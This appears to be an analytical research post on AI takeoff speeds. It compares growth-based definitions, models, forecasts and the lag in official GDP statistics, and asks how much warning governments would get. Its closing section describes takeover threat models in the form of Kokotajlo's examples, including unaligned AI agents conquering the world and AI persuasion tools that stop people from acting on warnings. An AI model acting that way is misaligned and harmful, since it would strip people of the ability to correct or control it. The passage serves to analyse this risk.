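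The warning from onset shrinks as AI output grows faster. If AI output multiplies by 2.5 each year, the warning is five years. If AI output grows tenfold each year, there is one year of 14% growth and then a doubling. Hanson's growth modes would be more extreme still. If AI output doubled every two weeks, it would go from 2% of human output to equality in about 11 weeks. If AI output only doubles each year, human output grows so much more slowly that total growth approaches 100% but never reaches it. In that case there is no one-year doubling for the criterion to refer to.

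Even the slow version of this path does not accelerate smoothly. With tripling, the doubling that ends just before the one-year doubling takes about two and a half years, and the doubling before that takes about 21 years. The ratio between them is above 8, three times the highest ratio in Davidson's table for the years since 1500. By his cut-offs this is a fast takeoff, although it passes Christiano's test for a slow one.

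When he wrote the reply, Christiano thought AI output was more than tripling each year. If that pace lasted until the one-year doubling, the simple model would imply a fast takeoff or one very close to the boundary. He had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to between 40% and 50%, but almost all of that probability now lay in worlds close to the boundary. He also expected several factors missing from the model to slow the takeoff.

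### How much people and AI need each other

The additive model assumes that an hour of AI work adds the same value whether or not people are working alongside it. In practice, AI and human work are often complements, so each makes the other more productive. Christiano regarded complementarity as "massive" at the time and thought that even a modest amount would slow takeoff significantly. One kind arises because AI systems handle short tasks before long ones, so people still have to join the pieces together. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this kind alone would make takeoff clearly slow.

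The formula Hanson used to combine growth modes shows how much this matters. In one simple case, world output is (√H + √A)², where H is human output and A is AI output. This expands to H + A + 2√(HA), where the last term is the extra output from people and AI working together. If A triples every year and H grows by 3% a year, annual growth in world output is 5.5%, 7.3%, 10%, 15%, 23%, 34%, 52%, 74% and then 100% in successive years. The warning from onset rises from four years to eight, and the warning from completion from two months to just over two years.

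That improvement depends on whether AI work or AI income triples each year. When AI work triples, AI's income grows only about 1.8-fold a year while AI is still a small part of this economy, because each extra unit of work is worth less. For AI's income to triple every year, AI work must grow almost ninefold a year at first and more than fourfold during the one-year doubling. The economy then grows by 8%, 15%, 33%, 63% and 100% in successive years. That is a slow takeoff with four years of warning from onset, the same as in the additive model, and about seven months from completion instead of two. So complementarity lengthens the warning by years for a given growth rate of AI work, but by only a few months for a given growth rate of AI income.

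Hanson estimated how strongly past growth modes had complemented each other. Farming mostly replaced hunting, since both needed the same land and labour, and that transition was sharp, while industry complemented farming and the transition was gradual. His estimates rest on the same poor ancient data, but they help explain why the Industrial Revolution is a reassuring precedent only if AI complements existing work as industry complemented farming. An AI that can replace a whole worker is closer to farming, which displaced hunting.

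Complementarity can also be much stronger than in the square-root formula. In a 2026 paper on automation, the economists Jones and Tonetti assume that every task is essential to production. The scarcest task then limits output, however cheap the others become. Suppose there are two kinds of task, equally important and equally productive at the start, and one is fairly hard to substitute for the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). If AI made output of one kind infinite, total output would only double. In their account of past growth, Jones and Tonetti found that freezing the set of automated tasks sharply reduces productivity growth, even though machines keep improving at the tasks they already do.

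This doesn't settle how abrupt the takeoff would be. Bottlenecks hold growth down while people still perform some essential tasks, and stop mattering when AI takes over the last of those tasks. If the remaining tasks are automated slowly, growth rises slowly. If AI becomes able to do nearly all of them at about the same time, growth could stay modest and then jump. One of Christiano's critics in the same discussion thought complementarity would be low enough to ignore. He cited Amdahl's law, the rule that the unimproved parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. He would expect a slow takeoff if he were persuaded that complementarity was too high to ignore.

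Growth economists disagree on the question. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and research, contrasts Jones and Tonetti's result with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) falls between the two. In its model, machines learn from the data that production generates, so a few fully automated sectors pull ahead of the rest of the economy. People keep doing a long tail of tasks that machines could do, because computing power is more valuable elsewhere. Growth still becomes explosive in the long run if the economy keeps accumulating capital. On such a path, people would see years of change in a few industries while world output remained fairly ordinary.

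### Capital, investment and AI research

AI workers also need buildings, machines and energy. In Davidson's growth model, if physical capital and technology stay fixed, even an unlimited amount of thinking raises GDP only about fourfold. He expects this kind of bottleneck to matter to some extent, so that going from 100 billion to a trillion AGIs might fall far short of doubling output. But a fourfold rise is still two doublings, so scarce capital could slow the takeoff without preventing a one-year doubling, particularly if AI reaches human level when there is plenty of underused equipment.

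Christiano applied the same point to AI research. Doubling the number of researchers doesn't double AI progress, because progress also depends heavily on computers and large experiments, and because researchers duplicate one another's work. Much of the recent growth in AI came from rapidly rising investment, which becomes harder to sustain once companies are already spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. He didn't think any of these obstacles would produce a slow takeoff by itself, but each raises the pace of AI progress needed for a fast one.

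Other forces could shorten the warning, mainly because the yearly growth factor in the additive model may not stay fixed. Christiano thought that only a few million people might be working on AI even ten or twenty years later. If half of all AI work went into improving AI, progress would speed up noticeably once AI could do the work of millions of people, long before it could do the work of billions. At that point AI output would be about a thousandth of human output. In the tripling model, it would add only about a fifth of a percentage point to world growth, and total output would not double within a year for more than six years. If the yearly factor then began to climb from three to five or ten, most of that time would disappear, and the GDP figures would not have shown the change.

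*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a broader loop. Better AI raises output, and higher output pays for more computing power, which produces better AI. Higher output also generates more data. The same loop can operate within a single AI company, with revenue in place of GDP, and the company can buy more chips without driving up their price much. Its investment can therefore accelerate well before the world economy does. Christiano similarly expected the returns to running more AI systems to rise as those systems improved. Investors who anticipate this could spend even faster as transformative AI approaches.

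### The paths compared

The table below compares the main paths calculated above. Warning from onset is in whole years, and "none" means that the first four-year doubling had not ended when the one-year doubling began.

| Path | Growth in the four years before the one-year doubling | Verdict | Warning from completion | Warning from onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, q = 1.5 | 30%, 37%, 46%, 64% | Slow | 5 years | 32 years |
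| Smooth, q = 2 | 20%, 25%, 33%, 50% | Slow | 2 years | 18 years |
| Smooth, q = 3 | 13%, 17%, 24%, 38% | Slow | 6 months | 11 years |
| Smooth, q = 4 | 11%, 14%, 20%, 32% | Slow (just) | 0 | 9 years |
| Smooth, q = 8 | 7%, 10%, 14%, 23% | Fast | None | 6 years |
| AI output × 2.5 a year | 11%, 21%, 39%, 68% | Slow | 1 year | 5 years |
| AI output × 3 | 6%, 10%, 23%, 52% | Slow | 2 months | 4 years |
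| AI output × 4 | 4%, 5%, 12%, 36% | Fast | None | 3 years |
| AI output × 10 | 3%, 3%, 4%, 14% | Fast | None | 1 year |
| AI work × 3, complementing people | 23%, 34%, 52%, 74% | Slow | 2 years | 8 years |
| AI income × 3, complementing people | 8%, 15%, 33%, 63% | Slow | 7 months | 4 years |

A fast takeoff on a smooth path can give more warning from onset than a slow one driven by AI. The smooth path with q = 8 gives six years of warning, while a path on which AI output triples every year gives four. It would be more useful for a planner to know which kind of path the economy is on than whether the takeoff would count as slow.

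One way to tell the AI-driven paths apart is by how much AI contributes to output shortly before the one-year doubling. Christiano thought a slow takeoff very likely if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars before AI became transformative, and the additive model is consistent with his view. Suppose human output is $100 trillion when the one-year doubling begins. If AI output triples each year, it is about $11 trillion two years before the doubling begins and $32 trillion one year before. If it quadruples each year, the figures are $3 trillion and $12 trillion.

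He thought that if revenue reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the verdict would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investments in AGI, and also on how one valued AI research compared with other intellectual work. Some reasonable ways of measuring output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one. The slow path with tripling passes the test by only two months, and the fast path with quadrupling fails it by only four, so the choice of accounting method could easily reverse the verdict.

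## Other definitions based on economic growth and the warning each implies

The result of Christiano's test can depend on two months of growth or on the choice of accounting method. Several other definitions also use the growth of world output, but they differ in which events begin and end the period they measure, and some don't measure a period. Only one guarantees more than a decade of abnormal growth, and Davidson, who proposed it, doesn't expect a takeoff to meet it.

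### An eight-year doubling before a two-year one

On a strict reading, Christiano's less famous prediction always leaves at least a year between the end of the eight-year doubling and the start of the first one-year doubling. On a smooth path with doubling-time ratio q, this gap is (8 − q)/(q − 1) years, or six years when q is 2 and sixteen months when q is 4. The corresponding gap after the four-year doubling is two years when q is 2 and zero when q is 4. Both tests draw the line between slow and fast takeoff at q = 4, so they classify smooth paths the same way, but the eight-year doubling ends earlier.

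In the additive model of AI-driven growth, human output grows only 1.27-fold in eight years, so the first eight-year doubling ends when AI output reaches about 58% of human output. If AI output multiplies by m each year, the first two-year doubling begins when AI output is 0.94/(m² − 2) of human output, or 13% if m is 3. The eight-year doubling ends before the two-year doubling begins only if m is about 1.9 or less. But total output never doubles within a year in this model unless m is above 2.

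So every additive takeoff that reaches a one-year doubling is fast under the eight-before-two rule. This is true even if AI output multiplies by only 2.1 a year, although economic growth would then exceed 5% for more than eight years before the one-year doubling. Anyone who expects AI mostly to replace human work should therefore expect the eight-year condition to fail, so its stronger guarantee would not apply.

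### Ratios between doubling times

The *Takeoff speeds report* classifies takeoffs by their largest doubling-time ratio, as slow below 2, medium between 2 and 4, and fast above 4. Limiting this ratio also limits how suddenly growth can change, so the definition implies a minimum warning even though it does not measure the time between two events.

Suppose output has been growing at 3% a year, which doubles it every 23 years, and each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before. Before output can double in one year, it has to go through doublings of roughly 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 years. The last three alone take more than ten years, and growth averages at least 12% a year in each. If growth never slows, the least possible warning from onset is about 14 years. A slow takeoff in Davidson's sense does give the long warning that many readers expect from Christiano's.

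The minimum warning is much shorter if the ratios can be larger. With ratios of almost 4, two intermediate doublings are enough, one taking about six years and the other about a year and a half. Growth can stay at 3% for most of the six years, so the minimum warning from onset is about two and a half years. Davidson's best guess included a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, so the 14-year guarantee would not apply to the takeoff he expected.

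His cut-offs are also stricter than Christiano's test. In his example, successive doubling times of 24, 8, 2 and 1 years give ratios of 3, 4 and 2, and the ratio of 4 is enough to make the takeoff fast. If growth is steady within each doubling, output more than doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling, so Christiano would call the same takeoff slow. People living through it would see ten years of growth at 9% or more before the one-year doubling began.

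### Growth thresholds

Davidson also proposes a measure in years, the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%, excluding growth that comes from recovery after a war or disaster. He chose 5% because it is well above the recent rate of about 3%, and so is a good sign that something extraordinary is happening. He chose 20% because he expects people to be struggling to keep up with events by then. He admits that both thresholds are fairly arbitrary, but he finds a number of years easier to think about than a ratio.

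The time growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% guarantees no warning, since it can be zero. But a forecast of that time is useful to a planner in a way that the label "slow" isn't. Growth has to pass 20% on its way to 100%, so that time is roughly the minimum warning from onset. Someone who predicts that it will be five years is also predicting about five years of warning or more.

A five-year average of growth, which last exceeded 5% in 1974, would mark the start of the warning period more reliably than a single year's growth, but would give less warning. If AI output triples each year, the first year of 5% growth ends a little over three years before the one-year doubling begins, while the first five-year period that averages 5% ends only about two years before it.

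Other definitions use a much higher rate of growth. Forecasting questions often concern the first year in which world output grows by 25% or 30%. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts of AI development Davidson built on, defines transformative AI as software that causes a tenfold acceleration in the growth of the world economy (quoted by Kokotajlo in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*). Ten times the current rate is about 30% a year. Her definition describes an event with no duration, so it can't distinguish a fast takeoff from a slow one. It also assumes that people use the software wherever that would be profitable, so AI could meet it before growth had changed at all.

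A first year of 30% growth guarantees no warning either, because the first year above 30% can be the one-year doubling itself.

### The definitions applied to the same paths

The table below applies each definition to seven of the growth paths worked out earlier. The verdicts use strict readings of the definitions. The ratio is the largest between the lengths of successive doublings, counted back from the first one-year doubling. The last two columns give the number of whole years until that one-year doubling starts, measured from the start of the first year with growth above 30% and from onset.

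| Path | Four before one | Eight before two | Largest ratio | Years from 5% to 20% growth | Warning from first 30% year | Warning from onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, q = 2 | Slow | Slow | 2 (slow) | 15 | 2 | 18 |
| Ten years at 18%, then 100% | Fast | Slow | 4.2 (fast) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Smooth, q = 4 | Slow (just) | Slow (just) | 4 (fast) | 7.5 | 1 | 9 |
| Smooth, q = 8 | Fast | Fast | 8 (fast) | 5 | 0 | 6 |
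| AI output × 3 a year | Slow | Fast | 8 (fast) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| AI output × 4 a year | Fast | Fast | 10 (fast) | 1.6 | 1 | 3 |
| One year at 83%, then 100% | Slow | Fast | 6 (fast) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Ranking the seven paths by how many years growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% gives the same order as ranking them by warning from onset. None of the slow-or-fast classifications preserves this order. The four-year criterion puts a takeoff with 18 years of warning in the same category as one with a single year, and it classifies the path with ten years at 18% growth as fast. Davidson's ratios classify every path except the smoothest as fast.

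The first year above 30% is nearly useless as a warning. Nobody can confirm that a year's growth exceeded 30% until the year is over, so the actual warning is a year shorter than each figure in that column. That leaves one year on the path with q = 2 and none on the others. Lowering the threshold to 25% adds a year on the q = 2 path and changes nothing on the others.

### Davidson's main measure, which concerns capability

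Davidson reports these growth figures but relies mainly on a different measure, the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy to when it could automate 100%. He weights each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that reorganising work around the AI would be profitable, and that organisations could do it within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone doing those tasks.

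This definition describes what AI could do, even if nobody uses it, while the growth measures describe what it has already done. Davidson prefers it partly because a shortage of factories and machines could hold output down while AI improved rapidly, and partly because economic signs can lag.

The 20% starting point is also a judgement call. He thought 5% was too low because a single success, such as driverless cars, might be enough to reach it, and 50% was too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then. AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of about $100 trillion, if people used it wherever it was profitable. He concedes that the share of tasks AI can automate is not straightforward to measure. A planner using this definition would therefore have trouble knowing when AI had reached 20%.

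He estimated its length with a model, and Open Philanthropy published the results. He guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) to train as AI able to do 20% of them. With growing investment in chips, software and training alone, a rough calculation gives eight years to cross that gap, and a fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gives about 12. When AI also takes over part of the research and raises output, the simulated time falls to about five years.

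Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, coded the model and ran it 10,000 times with different inputs (*An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*). The median result was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a technical account of the same model, gives a median of 3.6 years, so the exact figure isn't very reliable.

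Davidson then adjusted for what the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps in capability and delays in putting AI to work. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (January 2023), he gave about a 25% chance that the 20%-to-100% period would last less than one year, a 50% chance of less than three years, and an 80% chance of less than ten. These figures depend heavily on how much computing power it would take to train AGI. When he cut his median estimate of that requirement by a factor of 100,000, the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rose to about 40%.

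Ten years before AI could automate every cognitive task, the model's median doubling time for world output was 21 years, or about 3% annual growth. The doubling time fell to 8.4 years (about 9% growth) five years before that point, 2.4 years (about 33%) two years before, and 0.7 years (about 170%) one year before. Interpolating between these rates gives roughly five years from 5% growth to 20%, with growth reaching 20% about three years before full automation.

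That is an optimistic picture of how visible AI progress would be in the economy. The model includes no delay between developing AI and using it, so Davidson warns that its growth rates are too high. If AI does what its developers intend, he expects the step from using it in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95% to take around ten years, compared with about three years for the corresponding increase in what AI is able to do. Companies adopt new technology slowly, workers whose jobs are at risk will resist, and people will be reluctant to hand decisions to machines.

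Slower adoption of AI doesn't necessarily lengthen the period between 5% and 20% growth. Davidson expects the delays to be longer for weak AI than for strong AI. If early systems take years to spread and later ones take months, the first effects on growth arrive late and the rest follow soon after. He thinks this might more than cancel the other delays, making the time from 5% to 20% shorter than his model predicts.

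Cotra, in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says that Davidson's report and GATE, a later model of AI and the economy by Epoch, also measure takeoff by world output. Davidson, however, gives priority to the capability measure. Cotra prefers a non-GDP measure: how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world makes in each calendar year once AI can automate science.

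People who use the same measure still make very different forecasts. Greenblatt, who reviewed GATE, found that the 95th-percentile scenario on its website was much less aggressive than his own median expectation, and he couldn't tell which inputs accounted for the difference.

### How likely forecasters think each condition is

A growth-based definition can time a takeoff only if growth reaches the threshold that marks its end. Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks whether world GDP will grow by at least 30% in any of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. In October 2025 its 174 forecasters put the chance at 58%, which leaves a 42% chance that growth would stay below 30% in all 15 years. On a related question, the median date for the first year of at least 30% growth was January 2055, with a range from 2035 to 2123.

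Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* asks about the gap between AGI and the first year in which world GDP is 25% above its previous peak. In January 2025 the median was 3.96 years, and the middle half of the distribution ran from −1.94 to 14.8. By October the median was 3.36. Forecasters probably meant that 25% growth would come three or four years after AGI, although the title, read literally, suggests that a positive number means growth comes first. I infer this from other forecasts on the site. In a Metaculus listing from September 2025, the median date for transformative AI was December 2040, more than 14 years before the median date for 30% growth.

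If that is right, a year of 25% growth is more likely to come after AGI than to give warning of it. But as of January 2025, the probability that the growth would come first was still more than a quarter, so planners shouldn't rely on either order.

Metaculus put the chance of meeting the four-year criterion at 57% in February 2025, with 221 forecasters and a spread from 43% to 67%. It was still 57% in October, after one more person had answered. That implies a 43% chance of failing the test, which is within the 40% to 50% that Christiano later gave to a fast takeoff. The agreement is weak evidence, because forecasters may have followed Christiano, who invented the test.

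The 61% for an eight-year doubling before a two-year one is slightly higher than the other percentage, but comparing them doesn't show which test a takeoff is more likely to pass. The question behind the 61% is loosely worded, so the two percentages answer different questions.

Even if the 57% is right, it is only the probability that the two doublings occur in the required order. A planner might misread it as a 57% chance of four years' warning. That order guarantees no more than about ten and a half months of warning from onset, even if growth never slows. Multiplying that by 57% gives a guaranteed average of only six months.

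Suppose a government needs three years from the first abnormal growth to set up an inspection regime. If every slow takeoff were like the path with a single year at 83%, and every fast one were an overnight leap, the government would never have enough time. If every slow takeoff were smooth with q = 2, and every fast one were like the path on which AI output quadruples each year, it would always have enough. Both cases are consistent with a 57% chance of a slow takeoff. The government needs to know the probability that growth will stay above 5% for at least three years before output first doubles in a year, which none of these Metaculus questions covers.

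## When a doubling would show in official statistics, and what they miss

Statisticians calculate world output from national accounts months later, so a government that needs three years to set up an inspection regime can't count its warning time from the day growth turns abnormal. On the path where AI output triples every year, waiting for the annual figures cuts the warning from four years to less than two. AI can also change the world in ways that show up in output figures late or never.

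### How the world figure comes about

Each country's statistics office adds up the value of what its economy produced, adjusts for inflation, and publishes the growth of real gross domestic product (GDP). World growth is the average of these national rates, weighted by each country's share of world output. Those shares depend on whether output is converted at market exchange rates or at purchasing-power rates, which adjust for price differences between countries. Purchasing-power rates give poorer countries more weight because things like rent and haircuts cost less there.

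The International Monetary Fund (IMF) uses purchasing power in its headline figure for world growth. The World Bank uses market exchange rates and average prices of 2010–19, according to its *Global Economic Prospects, June 2022* (2022). The IMF's January *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) put growth in 2025 at 3.3% by purchasing power and 2.8% at market exchange rates. Output would double in 21 years at 3.3% growth and in 25 years at 2.8%.

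Purchasing power gives the higher figure because poorer countries have been growing faster. An AI boom that began in a rich country would raise the market-rate figure more. The United States has roughly a quarter of world output at market rates and 15% by purchasing power. If its economy started growing at 60% a year while the rest of the world stayed at 3%, the first four-year doubling of world output would end after about 3.2 years at market rates and 4.2 years by purchasing power. The choice of exchange rate would therefore move the event that Christiano's test depends on by about a year.

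The IMF's market-rate series would understate such a boom. According to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the series weights countries by their average dollar output over three years, so a country growing much faster than the rest counts for less than its current share. The IMF publishes no figure for world output in constant dollars, so anyone checking its data for a doubling has to compound the yearly growth rates.

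### Release dates and revisions

The IMF issues full reports in April and October and shorter updates in January and July. Its first estimate of a year's growth comes out the following January. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, January 2022* (2022), for example, appeared on 25 January and estimated growth for 2021.

That first estimate is partly a forecast. In January 2026, the latest quarterly world growth rate the IMF reported was for the third quarter of 2025 (2.4% at an annual rate). It published the fourth-quarter rate, 3.9%, in mid-April in its *World Economic Outlook* (2026), so quarterly world figures take about three and a half months. The World Bank takes longer to release the full accounts. It released the 2025 accounts on 1 July 2026, according to its *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026), and the 2024 accounts in its *World Development Indicators, July 2025 update* (2025).

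Statisticians then revise the figures. By October 2026 the IMF's figure for growth in 2025 had risen from 3.3% to 3.5%, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). National offices can revise several years of figures at once. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2024) announced that its September update would cover GDP from 2019 to early 2024.

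Revisions of this size would hardly move the date of a four-year doubling. An extra 0.2 points in each of four years changes output by less than 1%, about two weeks of growth in an economy growing at 19% a year. Revisions matter more at the beginning of a takeoff. In January 2026 the IMF thought rapid AI adoption might add up to 0.3 points to world growth that year, barely more than the later revision to 2025. Revisions could also be larger during a takeoff, because IMF staff fill gaps in the data with their own estimates and would have no comparable period to guide them.

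### The months that remain

Annual growth figures add to the delay from publication dates because they compare a whole year's output with the whole of the year before, so growth late in the year barely counts until the next. In the near-worst case, output grows by 83% in a single year after decades at 3%, and then doubles. On the last day of the 83% year, output is 83% higher than a year earlier, but the year's total is only 39% higher than the previous year's.

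The table gives the first annual figure above 5% on that path and on two versions of the additive model. It assumes the first one-year doubling begins on 1 January. The last two columns give the warning, measured from publication to the start of the doubling. A negative number means the doubling had already begun.

| Path | Warning from onset | First annual figure above 5% | Left after the IMF's January estimate | Left after the World Bank's July release |
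|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year at 83%, then 100% | 12 months | 39% | −1 month | −6 months |
| AI output × 3 a year | 48 months | 7.7% | 23 months | 18 months |
| AI output × 4 a year | 36 months | 8.2% | 11 months | 6 months |

Each additive path loses about two years of warning. One year passes before the first abnormal year is over, and another is lost because that year's total is less than 5% above the previous year's. With tripling, output grows by 5.6% from the start of that year to its end, but the annual total rises by only 4.6%. The smooth path with a doubling-time ratio of 2 loses only about 13 months out of 18 years.

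The completed four-year doubling appears much later. On both paths in the table that count as slow, annual totals show it only after the first one-year doubling has finished, so official confirmation that the takeoff was slow would come too late to warn of that doubling.

Quarterly figures would help in the near-worst case, where output in the first quarter of the abnormal year would be growing at an annual rate of about 38% over the previous quarter. If the IMF kept to its usual schedule, it would report this in July, five and a half months before the one-year doubling began. That rate would be too high to mistake for noise. Smaller accelerations are harder to see in quarterly data, since the world rate rose from 2.4% to 3.9% between the last two quarters of 2025 without any takeoff. China's rate rose from 2.4% to 6.1% over the same period, by the IMF's estimates.

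### Telling acceleration from a rebound

The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 because of the pandemic, and the IMF first estimated that it grew by 5.9% in 2021. That is above both Davidson's 5% threshold and the growth rate in the first abnormal year on the tripling path. Someone who watched only the yearly growth rate would have gotten a false alarm.

Comparing output with its earlier trend shows whether fast growth is a rebound, which brings output back towards the trend from below, or an acceleration, which carries it above the trend. Output in 2021 was only about 3% higher than in 2019, whereas steady growth of 3.5% a year would have made it 7% higher. In *A Disrupted Global Recovery*, a post on the IMF's blog, Gopinath (2022) expected losses through 2024 to total nearly $13.8 trillion compared with pre-pandemic forecasts. A rebound also fades, and the IMF already expected growth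 to fall to 4.4% in 2022.

The level test works badly if a takeoff begins just after a slump. Suppose output falls by 3% and then grows by 7.7%, the first abnormal annual figure on the tripling path. Growth averages 2.2% a year over the two years, so the acceleration looks like an ordinary recovery. Waiting another year for the next figure, 16%, would leave 11 months of warning instead of 23.

Regional slumps can also distort world growth figures. In October 2026 the IMF forecast that war would shrink the economies of Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar by 15% or more that year, Khaleej Times reported. Their eventual recovery will add to world growth for reasons unrelated to AI. In the meantime, the war hides some of the growth that AI investment is producing.

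### Cheaper goods and the price basket

To remove inflation, statisticians have to decide how much weight to give each price. Suppose AI cuts the prices of goods that account for half of all spending by a factor of ten, and other prices stay the same. Last year's basket of purchases now costs 55% of what it did, so the same spending counts as 82% more output. If those prices instead fall by a factor of 10,000, the basket costs just over 50% of what it did, and measured output rises by about 100%, although the technology is a thousand times more productive than in the first case.

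Both figures would still be an unmistakable signal. The problem is worse when the cheaper goods are a small part of spending. If they account for 5%, measured output rises by 4.7% when they become ten times cheaper and by 5.3% when they become 10,000 times cheaper. A drastic change confined to a few industries could therefore look like a year of ordinary strong growth.

This example uses last year's basket throughout, but many statistics offices update the weights every year, so the result depends on how people change their spending. If prices fall gradually and people keep spending half their money on the cheaper goods, a tenfold price fall raises measured output about 3.2 times and a 10,000-fold fall raises it 100 times. With updated weights, progress therefore fails to show in measured output only if spending moves to other things. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology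 paths*, cites evidence that this has happened before. Important categories of goods took a growing share of spending as they became abundant, then a shrinking share once people had nearly enough of them.

### Full automation without explosive growth

Economists have usually expected full automation to speed up growth. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) found that growth typically speeds up in models where AI lets capital do work that people used to do, and speeds up further where AI also produces new knowledge. The usual objection is that people will still perform some essential tasks, and that these will be bottlenecks.

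Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, has since argued that growth in measured output might stay moderate even if machines can do everything. Real growth is the average of all goods' growth rates, each weighted by the good's share of spending. In his example, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People soon have so much food that they spend most of their money on music. Measured growth then falls from 5% towards 1%, even though people have as much food as they would have had without the invention, and music as well.

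In a more extreme model by Trammell, the supply of each good becomes infinite in turn. By the time any good is free, people have already shifted their spending to newer ones that are still scarce, and measured growth stays constant forever. He compares this to books, where anyone can now read *The Canterbury Tales* online for free, but readers spend their money on new books.

The technology that automates existing work could also make new kinds of goods possible, so slow-growing new goods may well appear just as automation speeds up everything else. According to *The Ambiguous Economics of Full Automation*, standard models all predict that full automation accelerates GDP growth, but this result can fail once the models allow for new goods.

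Trammell also takes seriously the possibility of very fast growth. If robots can build robots, their population grows at the rate each robot can copy itself, multiplied by the share of output invested. He notes that an octopus can reproduce 250,000-fold in a year, so the physical limit on copying is very high. He also thinks machines working a hundred times faster than people could compress a thousand years of economic history into ten.

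He gives about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as land or human company, permanently holds growth below ten times today's rate, or about 33% a year. If nothing does, he still sees a one in four chance that growth peaks below that level. Together these make an even chance that sustained growth never exceeds 33% a year. A one-year doubling requires 100% growth, so his estimates make it somewhat more likely than not that growth never settles at a rate that doubles output every year, although he expects full automation. He calls his uncertainty imprecise, and a single year of faster growth could still occur. But in many of the worlds he considers plausible, the one-year doubling in Christiano's test might never appear in the statistics, even late.

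Going back to fixed prices from some base year would not solve the problem. Trammell points out that if technology turned the oceans into orange juice, output at today's prices would rise hugely, but the economy would not have become enormously more productive in any useful sense.

He separates this problem from errors that statisticians could in principle correct. One is that companies often introduce software for free, so its value never enters GDP. Economists working on a measure called GDP-B ask people how much money they would accept to give up such products. Another error is leaving out unpaid work at home. If someone uses a free AI system to prepare a contract instead of paying a lawyer, measured output falls, even though the person still has the contract.

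### Reorganisation comes before the gains

New technology can reduce measured productivity at first. Economists who study steam engines, electric dynamos and computers argue that firms had to redesign their work around these technologies before they benefited. Workers spend time on training and new procedures, and most of that effort does not count as output, even though it will raise output later.

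Unmeasured investment in reorganisation delays the rise in measured growth and makes it steeper. Suppose that on the tripling path, firms divert work worth 3% of world output into reorganisation three years before the one-year doubling. Measured growth for that year would be 4.4% instead of 7.7%, so the first annual figure above 5% would come out a year later, leaving 11 months of warning. Once the diverted workers return to ordinary production, measured growth is higher than the underlying improvement, because the earlier investment never appeared in the accounts.

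Spending on chips and data centres, by contrast, raises measured output straight away, because statisticians count it as investment. The IMF estimated that technology investment added about 0.3 percentage points to US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Imported equipment offsets part of the boost to US output but not to world output, since one country's imports are another's output. World output can therefore rise early in an AI boom because of this investment, before AI itself produces much.

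### Factories and machines

Scarce capital delays the signal in official statistics but does not remove it. Davidson's model allows output to rise fourfold without new capital or technology. How clearly the statistics would show this rise depends on how long it takes. If it were spread evenly over eight years, output would grow 19% a year, just fast enough to double in four years. Over twelve years, growth would be 12% a year, too slow for a four-year doubling.

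After that, output grows only as fast as people or machines add to the capital stock, unless technology improves. If the world's buildings and equipment were worth three years of output before the increase, they would be worth only nine months of it afterwards. If people then invested a quarter of output and 5% of the capital wore out each year, the stock would grow by about 28% a year and output would double in under three years. At that rate, output could keep doubling within four years, but not within one. Better technology could push growth higher, and Trammell's self-copying robots are an extreme case of machines that make more machines quickly.

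### AI that companies use themselves

A company that uses its own AI for research doesn't sell that work, so statisticians have no price for it. Under international accounting rules, they generally value in-house research and software at what it cost to make. If a company spends $10 billion on computing for research, and better AI raises the work done from the equivalent of 1,000 researchers to a million, statisticians record $10 billion of output in both cases, although the company may be improving its AI far faster than before.

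The usual economic reply is that research is only valuable if it leads to something people want, and official statistics count sales of the resulting products. That is true of most research, and it implies that in-house use only delays when the growth appears in the figures. But the delay lasts as long as the company chooses to keep its best systems to itself. The figures would miss the whole change if those systems affected the world in some other way before the company sold anything they had made.

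## Whether people can still intervene by the time growth accelerates

All the warning periods calculated so far end when the first one-year doubling begins, but governments won't necessarily lose the power to act on that date. They might keep it for decades afterwards, or lose it years earlier, while growth still looks ordinary. In that case, unusual growth would come too late to serve as a warning.

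### The point of no return

Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), argues that the date that matters is the point of no return, the day when people trying to reduce the risk from AI lose most of their ability to do so. He argues that this day could come years before any AI holds political power, and years before a four-year doubling of world output. He quotes Toby Ord on climate change, where the harm can arrive long after the last chance to prevent it.

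In one of his three examples, a company has built a superhuman AI agent and still keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to align it (make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend), rivals will soon have their own, and it is too late to persuade them to wait. The AIs might take years to conquer the world, but people can no longer prevent it. In another example, AI persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no company or government will listen to warnings, although AI is still weak at everything else.

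The remaining example is a slow takeoff. Weak, narrow AIs spread through the economy and begin to drive it, AI abilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and so much money is at stake that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow down. Economic growth does give a warning in this case, but the profits behind it have already made slowing down politically impossible. Anyone who waited for clear growth before acting would have better evidence by then, but would also face the strongest opposition.

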